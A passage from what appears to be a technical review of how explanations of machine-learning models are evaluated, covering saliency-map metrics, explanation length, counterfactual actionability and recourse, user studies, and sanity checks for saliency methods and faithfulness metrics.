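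| Test | Integrated gradients | Same, blurred | SmoothGrad | Same, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.387 | 0.565 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.059 | 0.134 | 0.101 | 0.109 |
| Average drop (lower is better) | 96.9% | 45.0% | 97.0% | 49.1% |
| ROAD (lower is better) | 0.292 | 0.213 | 0.447 | 0.185 |

The change in average drop follows almost automatically from sparsity. This test multiplies every pixel by its attribution, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and measures how much of the classifier's score is lost. A sparse heatmap blacks out nearly the whole photograph, so the classifier loses nearly all of its score, no matter how well chosen the few bright pixels are.

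Vandersmissen and Oramas explain the insertion results by noting that convolutional filters respond to connected regions, so restoring a patch helps the classifier more than restoring the same number of isolated pixels. Deletion favours the sparse maps because removing the pixels with the steepest gradients makes the classifier's score drop sharply, much as an adversarial attack does.

Blurring adds no information about the model, yet it raised SmoothGrad's insertion score from far below that of integrated gradients to slightly above that of blurred integrated gradients. This gain may not be entirely an artefact, because blurring also averages out noise, and the improvement on ROAD suggests that the blurred rankings may be better in some respects. Still, a gap in insertion scores between a sparse method and a smooth one is weak evidence about which describes the model more accurately.

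### How error falls as explanations grow

The drawbacks of short explanations are easier to see when one procedure produces explanations of several sizes. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) did this for tabular data. They converted each record into yes-or-no conditions, such as "debt is at most 30% of income", and explained an output by giving weights to at most $k$ conditions. The weighted conditions had to add up to the model's exact output for that record.

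To measure what such an explanation misses, they alter the record at random and keep the versions that still fit the explanation. The relevance error is how much the model's output differs across those versions. For a yes-or-no model, it is the share of those versions that get the opposite answer. In their example, six conditions might be needed to guarantee a loan approval, while income and debt alone leave an error of 2%.

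For neural networks on four datasets, the error from both fitting methods kept falling as the limit rose from one condition to eight, and neither curve flattened within the range tested. The error could have stopped falling, because each extra condition improves the fit but also narrows the set of matching records. Each one also loosens the theoretical guarantee by a factor of about 1.37 at the setting used.

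The error that remains at a given explanation size depends heavily on the model. With five conditions, the exact fitting method had a relevance error of 0.7% on a credit-approval dataset, 9.4% on census data and 22.5% on the Nomao dataset. More samples don't remove this error. With the limit at five, the error levelled off at 1,000 samples on two datasets and at 5,000 on the other two, and the rest came from describing the model with only five weights.

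LIME did worse at every size. On COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, its error did not fall steadily as explanations grew longer, and at eight conditions it was about four times that of the exact method. Koriche and colleagues attribute this to LIME's weights not having to reproduce the output being explained. A longer explanation is more accurate only if the method chooses the additions well.

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) found the same thing for explanations built from concepts. A concept here is a direction in a network's internal representation that might correspond to fur or a wheel, and the explanation gives each concept an importance for each class. The paper's faithfulness measure, SURF, multiplies each concept's strength by its importance, adds up the results, and compares the totals with the model's outputs across all classes.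 SURF has no trained parts of its own, so it can't make up for errors in the explanation.

They tested seven concept methods on an image classifier with 101 classes, increasing the number of concepts each time:

- **MCD and HU-MCD** improved steadily and then levelled off.
- **Sparse autoencoders** improved at first and then fluctuated.
- **CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE** barely improved, or got worse on at least one of SURF's two error measures.

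Kumar and Ahuja say that the curves that do improve level off quickly. They suggest the plateau as a natural place to stop, but don't specify a number of concepts. Earlier papers had set that number more or less arbitrarily, at 10 for ICE and 25 for CRAFT. A plateau means only that more concepts of the same kind won't help much, so the explanation may still be unfaithful.

The ranking also depends on the number of concepts. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD with few concepts but less faithful with many, so scoring them at five concepts could give a different ranking from scoring them at 25. Counting concepts also favors both methods, because each of their concepts can combine several directions, while a concept in most of the other methods is a single direction. Five concepts from MCD may therefore be much more to take in than five from CRAFT.

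### How short should an explanation be?

The usual argument for short explanations is that people have limited attention. Koriche and colleagues cite classic psychological work suggesting that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory and struggle to reason about more than four or five interacting variables. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez add that a short explanation can apply to more inputs. If two features determine the output, the explanation covers every input that shares those two values, whatever the values of its other features.

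The argument from memory works well for lists of reasons but is much weaker for heatmaps. Someone looking at a highlighted bird sees one bird, even if it covers 5,000 pixels. The same number of pixels scattered over the photograph would be far harder to interpret but could have the same concentration score.

The argument against short explanations is that they leave out causes. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez accept this as a loss of factual accuracy, which a small tolerance limits. But leaving out one cause can also distort the causes that remain. Koriche and colleagues give the example of a borrower whose interest rate is 8%, where a short credit history adds 11 percentage points and a low debt ratio subtracts 3. If the explanation can name only one condition and must still add up to 8%, the best option is to assign 8 points to the credit history. The borrower then doesn't learn that the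 low debt ratio helped, and gets the wrong figure for the credit history.

Redundant causes are the easiest to leave out of a short explanation. In the three-input model from the previous section, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are interchangeable, so a short explanation can include $x_1$ and omit $x_2$ without any apparent loss. A reader who then tried to lower the score by removing $x_1$ would find that the score didn't change.

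## Can someone act on the explanation?

People usually want an explanation so they can act on it, but papers use "actionable" in at least three senses. In a scorecard, it usually means that a small change to the input would change the model's output. In a user study, it means that people make better decisions with the explanation than without it. Among researchers who study the insides of neural networks, it means that an insight led to a change in a model, or in how people use one, and that someone tested whether the change worked. An explanation could show a refused applicant how to get the loan approved without improving the loan officer's judgement or showing the developer anything to fix.

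### Why this output and not its closest rival?

To flip a decision, a change has to lift some other output above the chosen one. The gap it has to close is the margin:

$$\Delta = u_a - u_{a'}$$

Here $u_a$ is the model's logit for the chosen output (its raw score, before conversion to a probability) and $u_{a'}$ is the logit of the best rival. In Afifi's route planners, the rival is the best feasible stop that the planner didn't choose. A contrastive explanation attributes the margin to the inputs, where an ordinary attribution explains $u_a$ alone. The two can look very different, as a made-up dog classifier with two features shows:

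| Feature in the photograph | Adds to "beagle" | Adds to "foxhound" | Adds to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long ears | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Short legs | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 2 |

An ordinary attribution for "beagle" ranks the ears first. Deleting the ears lowers the beagle and foxhound scores by 5 each, so beagle still leads by 2, while deleting the legs produces a tie. The ears therefore explain why the beagle score is high, but not why it is higher than the foxhound score.

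In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) described an image classifier's internal representation of beagles with ten concepts and used integrated gradients to attribute the beagle–foxhound margin to them. One concept strongly favoured the foxhound, although a reader of an ordinary ranking of the concepts could easily take it for evidence of a beagle. Another mattered a lot for "beagle" in general but much less for distinguishing the two breeds. More of the concepts favoured the beagle when it was compared with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the classifier confuses with beagles less often.

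They then removed two concepts at a time for 202 pairs of classes. Removing concepts chosen by the contrastive ranking moved the margin in the predicted direction more than removing concepts chosen by a random ranking. The contrastive ranking also beat the ordinary importance ranking, mainly for concepts that favour the rival class. That comparison is a little unfair, since the ordinary ranking is meant for a different question.

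Afifi also reads the margin as a sign of confidence and describes the planners' average margins of about 2 logits as close calls, which is doubtful. Under the standard conversion to probabilities, a margin of 2 makes the chosen stop about 7 times as likely as its rival, but Afifi reports log-probability gaps of 8.5 to 9.9, which would make it thousands of times as likely. The two gaps should be equal unless the planner rescales its logits first, so a raw margin is not a reliable sign of confidence unless the scale is known.

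### Searching for a change that flips the decision

Afifi's counterfactual search starts from the margin. It runs only when the planner has a feasible alternative, and it considers seven kinds of change, each of which loosens a constraint. A customer's time window can close later, the service there can take less time, and the delivery or the pickup can shrink. For the whole route, the vehicle can carry more, the distance limit can rise and the depot can close later. The search then goes through four steps:

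1. For each allowed change $c$, estimate how large it must be to close the margin, by dividing the margin by its gradient: $\delta_c = \Delta \,/\, |\partial \Delta / \partial x_c|$.
2. Discard the change if the gradient points the wrong way, if the new value would be impossible (a negative demand, for instance), or if the change exceeds five times the current value. For values below 1, the cap is five units.
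3. Take the three smallest changes that remain, add 5% to each, and run the planner again for that one decision.
4. Return the first change that works, meaning that the rival becomes the planner's choice or that an alternative which broke a constraint becomes feasible.

Suppose the margin is 2 and falls by 0.5 for each unit added to a customer's window. The estimated extension needed to bring the margin to zero is 2 / 0.5 = 4 units. If the window now closes at time 6, the estimate is two thirds of the current closing time, well under the cap, so the search extends the window by 4.2 units and reruns the planner. If the margin fell by only 0.05 per unit, the estimate would be 40 units and the search would discard it.

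The rerun is necessary because the estimate assumes that the margin falls in a straight line. If the effect fades, so that the margin after a change of $\delta$ is $2 - 0.5\delta + 0.05\delta^2$, then extending the window by 4.2 units still leaves a margin of about 0.8. No extension would work, since the margin never drops below 0.75. The search can also discard a change that would have succeeded, because a gradient can be nearly zero just before a sharp drop.

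### Why finding a counterfactual proves little

Afifi's main actionability score is the share of decisions for which this search finds a counterfactual, which ranges from 32% to 49% depending on the model. Afifi calls these rates lower bounds because a larger search could only raise them. The same planner could score higher with seven replays instead of three, or with two changes at once. Comparing planners under the same search budget only partly solves this problem, because a straight-line estimate is more accurate for some models than for others, so the search may miss more counterfactuals in one planner than in another.

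The cap is also loose for something meant to find small changes. A vehicle's capacity could rise from 20 pallets to 120 and stay within it. The rerun covers only one decision, so a successful counterfactual may still lead to a worse route overall.

A high rate isn't even clearly good. With the same gradient, a margin of 0.2 needs a change ten times smaller than a margin of 2, so the score favours models that barely prefer their own choices. (The conflict with robustness can be proved, as a later section explains.)

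The most serious objection is that the person may be unable to make the change. A dispatcher can perhaps ask a customer to accept a later delivery, but can't make the truck bigger. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) examines this problem in lending, where companies often give the features that SHAP or LIME ranks highest as the reasons in refusal letters. The paper calls these "reasons without recourse".

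One of their toy datasets shows how this happens. The most accurate model approves only people under 60 who have at least 60,000 in savings, so it refuses a 65-year-old regardless of savings. It approves a quarter of the 160 people in the data. Relative to that average, the Shapley values for a 65-year-old with low savings are −0.125 for age and −0.125 for savings. These values correctly compare the applicant with the average, but they are useless as advice because they attribute half the difference to savings when no amount of saving would change the decision.

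In an example from a real credit dataset, an applicant could not have gained approval by changing the four features that SHAP ranked highest. Some, such as age, were beyond the applicant's control, and changing the others, such as credit utilisation, could not have reversed the decision. But changing either monthly income or whether the applicant had multiple credit lines could have.

Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by a responsiveness score:

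$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\left[f(x + a) = \text{approve} \mid a \in A_j(x)\right]$$

The set $A_j(x)$ contains the changes that applicant $x$ could make to feature $j$, along with their side effects (a longer account history also makes the applicant older). The score is the share of those changes that lead to approval. In their example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve this person with two loans or none but, oddly, not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always leads to approval, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because nobody can choose to change it.

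This score is much closer to what an applicant needs than a bare counterfactual rate, but it depends on experts writing down what people can change. If they list only physical limits, the score is an upper bound. It also weights every reachable value equally, so clearing three loans counts the same as clearing one. Because it changes one feature at a time, a score of zero for every feature may mean either that the refusal is final or that the applicant has to change two things together.

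### Scoring the counterfactual itself

Researchers who compare methods for generating counterfactuals usually report four measures:

| Measure | Question | Typical calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the changed input get the desired output? | Share of attempts that succeed |
| Proximity | How far did the input move? | Sum of the absolute changes, or straight-line distance |
| Sparsity | How many features changed? | Number or fraction of features that differ |
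| Plausibility | Does the changed input look like real data? | Estimated probability density, or distance to the nearest training records |

Sparsity here has nothing to do with how an attribution spreads its credit, and a low number is better.

Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, ran 14 methods on 18 datasets and found none that was best on everything. Among methods that explain individual records, CADEX moved the inputs least, DiCE changed the fewest features, and PPCEF and CCHVAE produced some of the most realistic records. The nearest input with a different output can be a combination that no real person has, such as ten years of credit history at the age of 19. But proximity and plausibility don't always conflict, since PPCEF and CCHVAE also came second and third on proximity. Methods that look for one rule to suit everybody can fail on validity, as AReS did on census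 data, with a success rate of only 0.17.

None of the four measures assesses whether the person could make the change. Furman and colleagues list this as a separate property, and their software lets users mark which features can change, but the benchmark doesn't score it.

These measures also don't reliably match what people think of a counterfactual. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 participants to rate counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease on five qualities, such as plausibility and sufficient detail. There were 85 counterfactuals, and each got about 24 sets of ratings. Of seven automated metrics, only the "trust score" correlated significantly with the average rating. It compares the counterfactual's distance from its new class with its distance from the nearest other class. Its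 correlation was 0.307, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six metrics, including sparsity and proximity, had correlations between -0.1 and 0.1.

Those near-zero figures partly hide opposite patterns. For mushrooms, sparsity and proximity had moderate to strong negative correlations with some ratings, which Liedeker and colleagues take to mean that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, participants seemed to prefer fuller explanations, and for heart disease there was no clear pattern. (The rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no". The paper doesn't say whether the scale was reversed before the correlations were computed, and the direction of every preference depends on that.)

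Combining the metrics didn't help predict the ratings. Models trained on each possible subset of the metrics mostly did worse than guessing the average rating. But each dataset had only 25 or 30 counterfactuals, and models overfit easily on so few, so this is weak evidence that combining metrics can't help.

Asking people directly whether a change is feasible gets closer to measuring actionability. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) uses data in which 206 people rated 30 counterfactuals on feasibility and seven other qualities. But the raters judged changes that someone else would have to make.

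### Do people decide better with the explanation?

The most direct test is to give people a task with and without explanations and count their mistakes. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. They reviewed 3,735 cases about fraud, credit, income and maternal health. For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and decided "risk" or "no risk". Some cases had no explanation, as a control. The rest had an explanation from one of eight variants of Shapley values, which differ in what replaces a missing feature. Every participant saw different variants, and the screen layout never changed.

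Four of the variants show how far the automated scores were from people's reactions. The last three columns are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Accuracy and confidence are compared with having no explanation, and clarity is compared with the average explanation.

| What replaces a missing feature | Sparsity (average rank of 8, lower is sparser) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
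|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3.97 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Values from records with model outputs in a chosen range | 2.15 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |
| Values drawn independently for each feature | 4.98 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Values typical of similar records | 5.68 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |

The zero baseline had the best deletion score of all eight variants and the worst clarity. The sparsest variant, which also had the best insertion score, was the second most confusing. Participants found independent draws clearest, although that variant had an unremarkable deletion score and nearly the worst insertion score. When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues analysed individual cases, controlling for difficulty and experience, no standard metric was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Sparser explanations were associated with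 lower confidence.

The screen showed participants only the four features with the largest attributions. The fraud dataset has 54 features, so they couldn't see how much attribution the other 50 received. The study is therefore a poor test of whether people prefer short explanations to long ones, though it fairly tests sparsity as a scorecard computes it.

No variant reliably improved accuracy, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or harm. Several variants significantly increased confidence, by as much as 58% in the odds. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, in which people trust a system more than its performance justifies. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is worrying, but showing that people deferred to the model would also require evidence that they followed it more often when it was wrong.

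*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) also found that the heatmap method with the best scores wasn't the most helpful. The analysis covered 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology, each of whom saw heatmaps from only one of three methods. Grad-CAM colours broad regions, Guided Backpropagation produces something like an outline drawing, and LIME cuts out whole segments of the image. For each of 12 classes, participants looked at three photographs with their heatmaps, estimated how often the classifier gets that class right, and predicted which of six more photographs it would classify correctly.

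| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Entropy (lower is more concentrated) | 10.5 | 9.3 | 10.1 |

Grad-CAM users estimated accuracy significantly better than either of the other groups, and did better than the LIME group on single photographs. Yet Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven metrics. Trust and satisfaction didn't differ between the groups, so asking people whether they liked the heatmaps would not have revealed this difference. The benefit was small, given that guessing would get half the single photographs wrong.

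Part of Grad-CAM's advantage may come from how the heatmaps were displayed. Grad-CAM's heatmaps lay over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's lay over a faint one, and Guided Backpropagation's had no photograph behind them. However, every group also saw the original photograph above the heatmap.

Kares and colleagues also tested, class by class, whether better metric scores were associated with better estimates, and found several results they call counterintuitive. At least one probably comes from reading a metric backwards. They take a low "sparseness" value to mean a concise heatmap, which makes Grad-CAM's broad blobs the most concise and contradicts the entropy scores. The Quantus toolkit, which they used, computes sparseness as a Gini coefficient, so a high value means a more concentrated heatmap. With that correction, sparseness and entropy agree. More concentrated heatmaps were associated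 with better estimates for Guided Backpropagation and worse ones for Grad-CAM.

Even the corrected associations are shaky because they are based on only 12 classes. The statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between classes, so one unusually hard class with unusual heatmaps could produce a statistically significant result. The comparison between the three groups is less vulnerable to this problem because everyone judged the same classes.

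Studies often find little or no benefit from explanations. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of 68 user studies, found that heatmaps can improve performance but often make no difference or do harm. Benefits were more common when the task focused on the AI, as in the study by Kares and colleagues, than when it focused on the image. Other kinds of explanation usually outperformed heatmaps.

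### From an insight to a tested change

An explanation that doesn't help an analyst with a single case may still help a developer fix the model. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, define actionability with this wider use in mind. They call work that explains a model actionable if its insights guide decisions that people would not otherwise have made, towards some goal outside interpretability research, such as better performance or safety.

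They grade such work on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies the action, from a vague remark that the findings "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action works, from an untested idea to a systematic evaluation. Afifi's counterfactuals are fairly concrete, since each one specifies an input and an amount, but there is little validation of their usefulness. The replay confirms that the planner would choose differently, but Afifi leaves for future work whether dispatchers would diagnose or override routes faster.

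Work can start low on both dimensions and still prove useful later. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues that described certain layers of a language model as a memory of keys and values. The paper recommended no particular action, but others later used the idea to edit what a model had learned by changing its weights, and tested the results. In robotics, Agia and colleagues estimated how much each training demonstration helped or harmed a robot's performance, then matched the best existing results with a third of the original data.

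A successful change doesn't prove that the explanation behind it was right. For example, discarding training data might help for reasons unrelated to the estimates used to choose which data to discard. Orgad and colleagues therefore want such changes compared with ordinary alternatives, such as prompting or fine-tuning, and checked to see whether the effect carries over to other models and leaves unrelated abilities intact. When the action is a person's decision, they recommend measuring performance on the task itself. The fraud study's cases without explanations provide the baseline needed for this.

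## Would the explanation change if the model were random or retrained?

Acting on an explanation makes sense only if the explanation came from the model. An edge detector, a standard image-processing tool, outlines the bird in a photograph without using any classifier, and its outline can look much like a heatmap meant to explain the answer "bird". *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests to identify explanation methods that behave like edge detectors.

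### The original tests

The weight test replaces the model's learned weights with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back until all the layers are random. After each step, the evaluator explains the same image again and measures how similar the new explanation is to the original. In a variant, the evaluator randomises only one layer.

The label test trains a new model on data with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This model does no better than chance on new images, so its explanations should look different from those of a model trained on the correct labels.

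Gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed when the weights became random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM, also hardly changed. On the label test, Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps changed but still highlighted most of the handwritten digit, so a viewer could have mistaken them for a sensible explanation.

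Integrated gradients and a simpler method, the gradient multiplied by the input, gave mixed results. The bird's shape stayed visible after several blocks of layers had become random, but the signs of the attributions scrambled almost at once. Multiplication by the input explains both. Take four pixels with values (0, 0, 0.9, 0.8) and two sets of random gradients:

| Random gradients | Gradient × input |
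|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.5, 0.4, −0.6) | (0, 0, 0.36, −0.48) |
| (−0.2, 0.1, −0.5, 0.3) | (0, 0, −0.45, 0.24) |

Integrated gradients gives black pixels zero attribution whatever the weights are, so the shape in the image stays visible in the heatmap. The two attributions look similar if only their absolute values are compared, but opposed if the signs are kept. Whether integrated gradients passes therefore depends on how signs are handled, which many heatmap programs set without notifying the user.

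### What a failure can mean

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods that failed can't help with debugging a model. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of task could have caused the failures. For example, a correct explanation of a model trained on handwritten digits highlights the digit, but a random network may also respond to the digit because the image contains nothing else.

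They therefore built tasks in which a trained model has to use a different part of the image. In one, the model had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each picture paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now gave clearly different heatmaps for trained and random models, and its heatmap for the trained model highlighted only the espresso.

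This refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps don't depend on the model. The method is still unsafe on ordinary photographs, where its heatmaps can look the same for a trained model and one that has learned nothing. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that if both gradients and Guided Backpropagation pass the test on a suitable task, the test may be too easy to help anyone choose between them.

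Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. One is that noise does well. The test often measures similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which contains this factor for each pair of image patches $A$ and $B$:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is also close to zero. Low similarity counts as a good result, so a method that returned fresh random noise every time would get an almost perfect score. Gradients in many networks resemble noise, which may be part of why they passed so easily.

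The other problem is the order of randomisation. If a pixel has no effect on the output of the early layers, it can't affect any later layer, whether that layer's weights are learned or random. A faithful explanation should assign that pixel no relevance in either case, so it can't change completely while the early layers are intact. Binder and colleagues randomised the later layers of an image classifier and found that lake surfaces, skin and grass stayed irrelevant throughout. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. In one such network, randomising a layer left the scores for 1,000 classes strongly correlated with the originals. The model had changed only a little, so an explanation that changed drastically would have misrepresented it.

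Guided Backpropagation also beat gradients and integrated gradients in Binder and colleagues' occlusion test, which replaced patches of the image with blur. The weight test can therefore rank methods in the opposite order from a faithfulness test. However, occlusion results depend on the replacement, so this result doesn't show that Guided Backpropagation is the more faithful method.

### Repairing the weight test

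Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried two fixes. Their smooth version averages each explanation over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, and it randomises the model from the input end. Gradient methods scored worse once the averaging removed their noise, but the overall effect was modest. On one classifier, the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34.

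The efficient version drops similarity altogether. It randomises the whole model at once and computes how much more complex the explanation becomes:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the explanation for the trained model, $\hat e$ is the explanation for the random one, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the attribution values. A positive score means the random model's explanation is more disordered than the trained model's, as it should be if the latter's structure came from training. The evaluator needs only two explanations per image, and the order of the layers no longer matters.

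Guided Backpropagation moved above the gradient methods under this version. Random attributions scored lower than under the original test, but they still beat LRP-ε (a method that passes relevance back through the layers), Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad in some settings. No method scored best across all the datasets and models. Every method's explanations changed at least somewhat, so all the methods passed the yes-or-no form of the test.

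Like the entropy scores for concentration, the efficient version ignores where the attribution falls, so it would give a score of zero to an explanation whose values stayed the same but moved entirely from the bird to the background. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) nevertheless applies the test to aerial and satellite imagery, alongside a check that keeps the model fixed and compares explanations for two different classes.

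The result of the older versions of the test can still depend on which layers the evaluator randomises. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports an example in which shuffling one of four layers at a time gave correlations of 0.11, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.92 with the original explanation. A scorecard that records only "passed the sanity check" leaves out most of what a reader needs, including which layers were randomised.

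### Dividing a trained score by a random one

Some scorecards, including Afifi's, use "sanity" for a different statistic. The evaluator runs a deletion test on the trained model, runs it again on a copy with random weights, and divides:

$$r = \frac{D_{\text{trained}}}{D_{\text{random}}}$$

$D$ is the average drop in the output, for instance in log-probability, after perturbing the top-ranked inputs. The weight test measures whether the explanation differs between the trained and random models, while the ratio measures whether deleting the highlighted inputs has a larger effect on the trained model. An edge detector fails the weight test because it gives the same map for both models. It can still get a very good ratio, because deleting a bird's edges may lower a trained classifier's output far more than a random one's.

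The ratio is also fragile. Two invented models make the point:

| | Drop, trained | Drop, random | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.00 | 0.50 | 4 | 1.50 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 | 0.29 |

Deleting the top inputs affects model A much more, yet model B's ratio is over seven times higher, entirely because the deletion barely changed the output of B's random copy. A random network often responds weakly to its inputs, so tiny denominators are common, and they are hard to measure. If the true drop for B's random copy could lie anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, the ratio could lie anywhere from 20 to 60. If the drop came out slightly negative, the ratio would be negative and meaningless.

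A better method can get a lower ratio of the trained model's drop to the random model's. Suppose two methods both find inputs whose deletion lowers the trained model's score by 2.0. On the random model, the better method finds the inputs that matter most, and deleting them lowers the score by 0.5. The worse method finds inputs whose deletion lowers it by only 0.1. The better method therefore gets a ratio of 4 and the worse one 20.

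A high ratio also doesn't prove that the ranking is good, because a trained model may simply be more sensitive to every deletion. If deleting randomly chosen inputs causes a drop of 1.9 in the trained model and 0.5 in the random model, the ratio is already 3.8 without any explanation. Evaluators who use this statistic should report both drops, repeat the test with several random copies, and include a random ranking for comparison.

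### Testing the metrics themselves

Faithfulness metrics need sanity checks too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) takes its checks from psychological testing, which distinguishes validity (whether a test measures what it should) from reliability (whether it gives consistent results). Nobody can establish a metric's validity directly without knowing the correct explanations, but an unreliable metric can't be valid.

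They scored four explanation methods and an edge detector on 10,000 small photographs, using one classifier. They measured how consistently each metric ranked the methods across photographs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the ranking is always the same and 0 if it is no more consistent than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest alpha for any metric was 0.48. Including the edge detector made the rankings more predictable, and without it the highest alpha was 0.37. The metric that correlates each pixel's attribution with the effect of changing that pixel had an alpha between 0.04 and 0.18.

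A low alpha is a serious problem when judging a single explanation. It matters less for an average over thousands of photographs, which can be precise even when individual rankings vary. Some of the variation may also be real, since one method could be better at explaining predictions for frogs and another for trucks.

More troublingly, the ranking of methods depended on the order of deletion. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the most relevant pixels first, SHAP and gradient × input scored best. When they removed the least relevant pixels first, which should barely change the output if the explanation is good, the edge detector and a method called deep Taylor decomposition scored best and gradient × input scored worst. The edge detector therefore beat methods that use the model, even though it ignores the model entirely. Edge-like maps give low relevance to large areas of flat colour,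 and replacing those areas with an average colour removes little information that the classifier uses. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one model, so they present this as proof that such metrics can fail rather than as an estimate of how often they do.

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, turned the idea into a general procedure called MetaQuantus. It alters the input or the model's weights and checks that a metric's scores and rankings stay the same when the change is too small to affect the prediction, and shift when the change is disruptive. The result is a number between 0 and 1. The 2024 study of the weight test applied this procedure to the original and both repairs in 16 settings. A repaired version scored highest in every setting (the efficient one in nine, the smooth one in seven), but often by less than the margin of error.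 All the scores fell between 0.52 and 0.74, so the repaired tests are better than the original but not very reliable.

A more direct approach is to damage an explanation on purpose and see whether its score falls. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) did this with written explanations by withholding information from the system that wrote them. Kumar and Ahuja did it with concept explanations. The last layer of their image classifier multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, so those weights, rewritten as concepts and importances, explain the layer exactly. They started with this exact explanation, then randomised the importances, and after that the concepts as well. The table gives the error that three measures assigned to each version, where 0 is a perfect match with the model's class probabilities and 1 is no match.

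| Measure | Exact explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE's own measure | 0 | 0 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's own measure | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| SURF | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ICE's measure rebuilds the network's internal representation from the concepts without using the importances, so it can't detect errors in them. ConceptSHAP's measure trains a small extra network with about a million parameters, and it gave its best score to the entirely random explanation. Only the score from SURF, Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, got worse at each step.

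These failures are decisive evidence against the two older measures. SURF's success is weaker evidence in its favor, because SURF adds up concepts times importances just as the last layer adds up inputs times weights, so the exact explanation was bound to get a perfect score. The check also covers only the last layer, where an exact explanation is available.

### Agreement between retrained models

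Randomising the weights should change an explanation. Retraining the model from another random seed also changes the weights, but here many scorecards count change as a fault. Stability is the agreement between explanations from $M$ such copies, averaged over all pairs:

$$S(x) = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j} \mathrm{sim}\left(\phi^{(i)}(x),\, \phi^{(j)}(x)\right)$$

Here $\phi^{(i)}(x)$ is the attribution for input $x$ from copy $i$, and sim measures similarity, for example by rank correlation or the share of top features they have in common.

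An edge detector is perfectly stable across retrained copies of a model because its output doesn't depend on the model. A faithful method may have no stability if the copies rely on different features, as in the Quantus guidelines' example of a model that switches between two correlated features.

Exchanging the explanations can show whether such a difference is real. If deleting the first copy's top feature changes that copy's output and leaves the second copy's alone, the copies really do work differently, and the explanations were right to disagree. If each copy reacts just as strongly to the features highlighted for the other, the method is the likelier culprit. Dembinsky and colleagues describe a stricter test, from Kindermans and colleagues, that removes the ambiguity. The evaluator alters the model in a way that provably leaves its behaviour unchanged, so any change in the explanation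 is the method's fault. (A later section covers proofs that stability can conflict with other criteria.)

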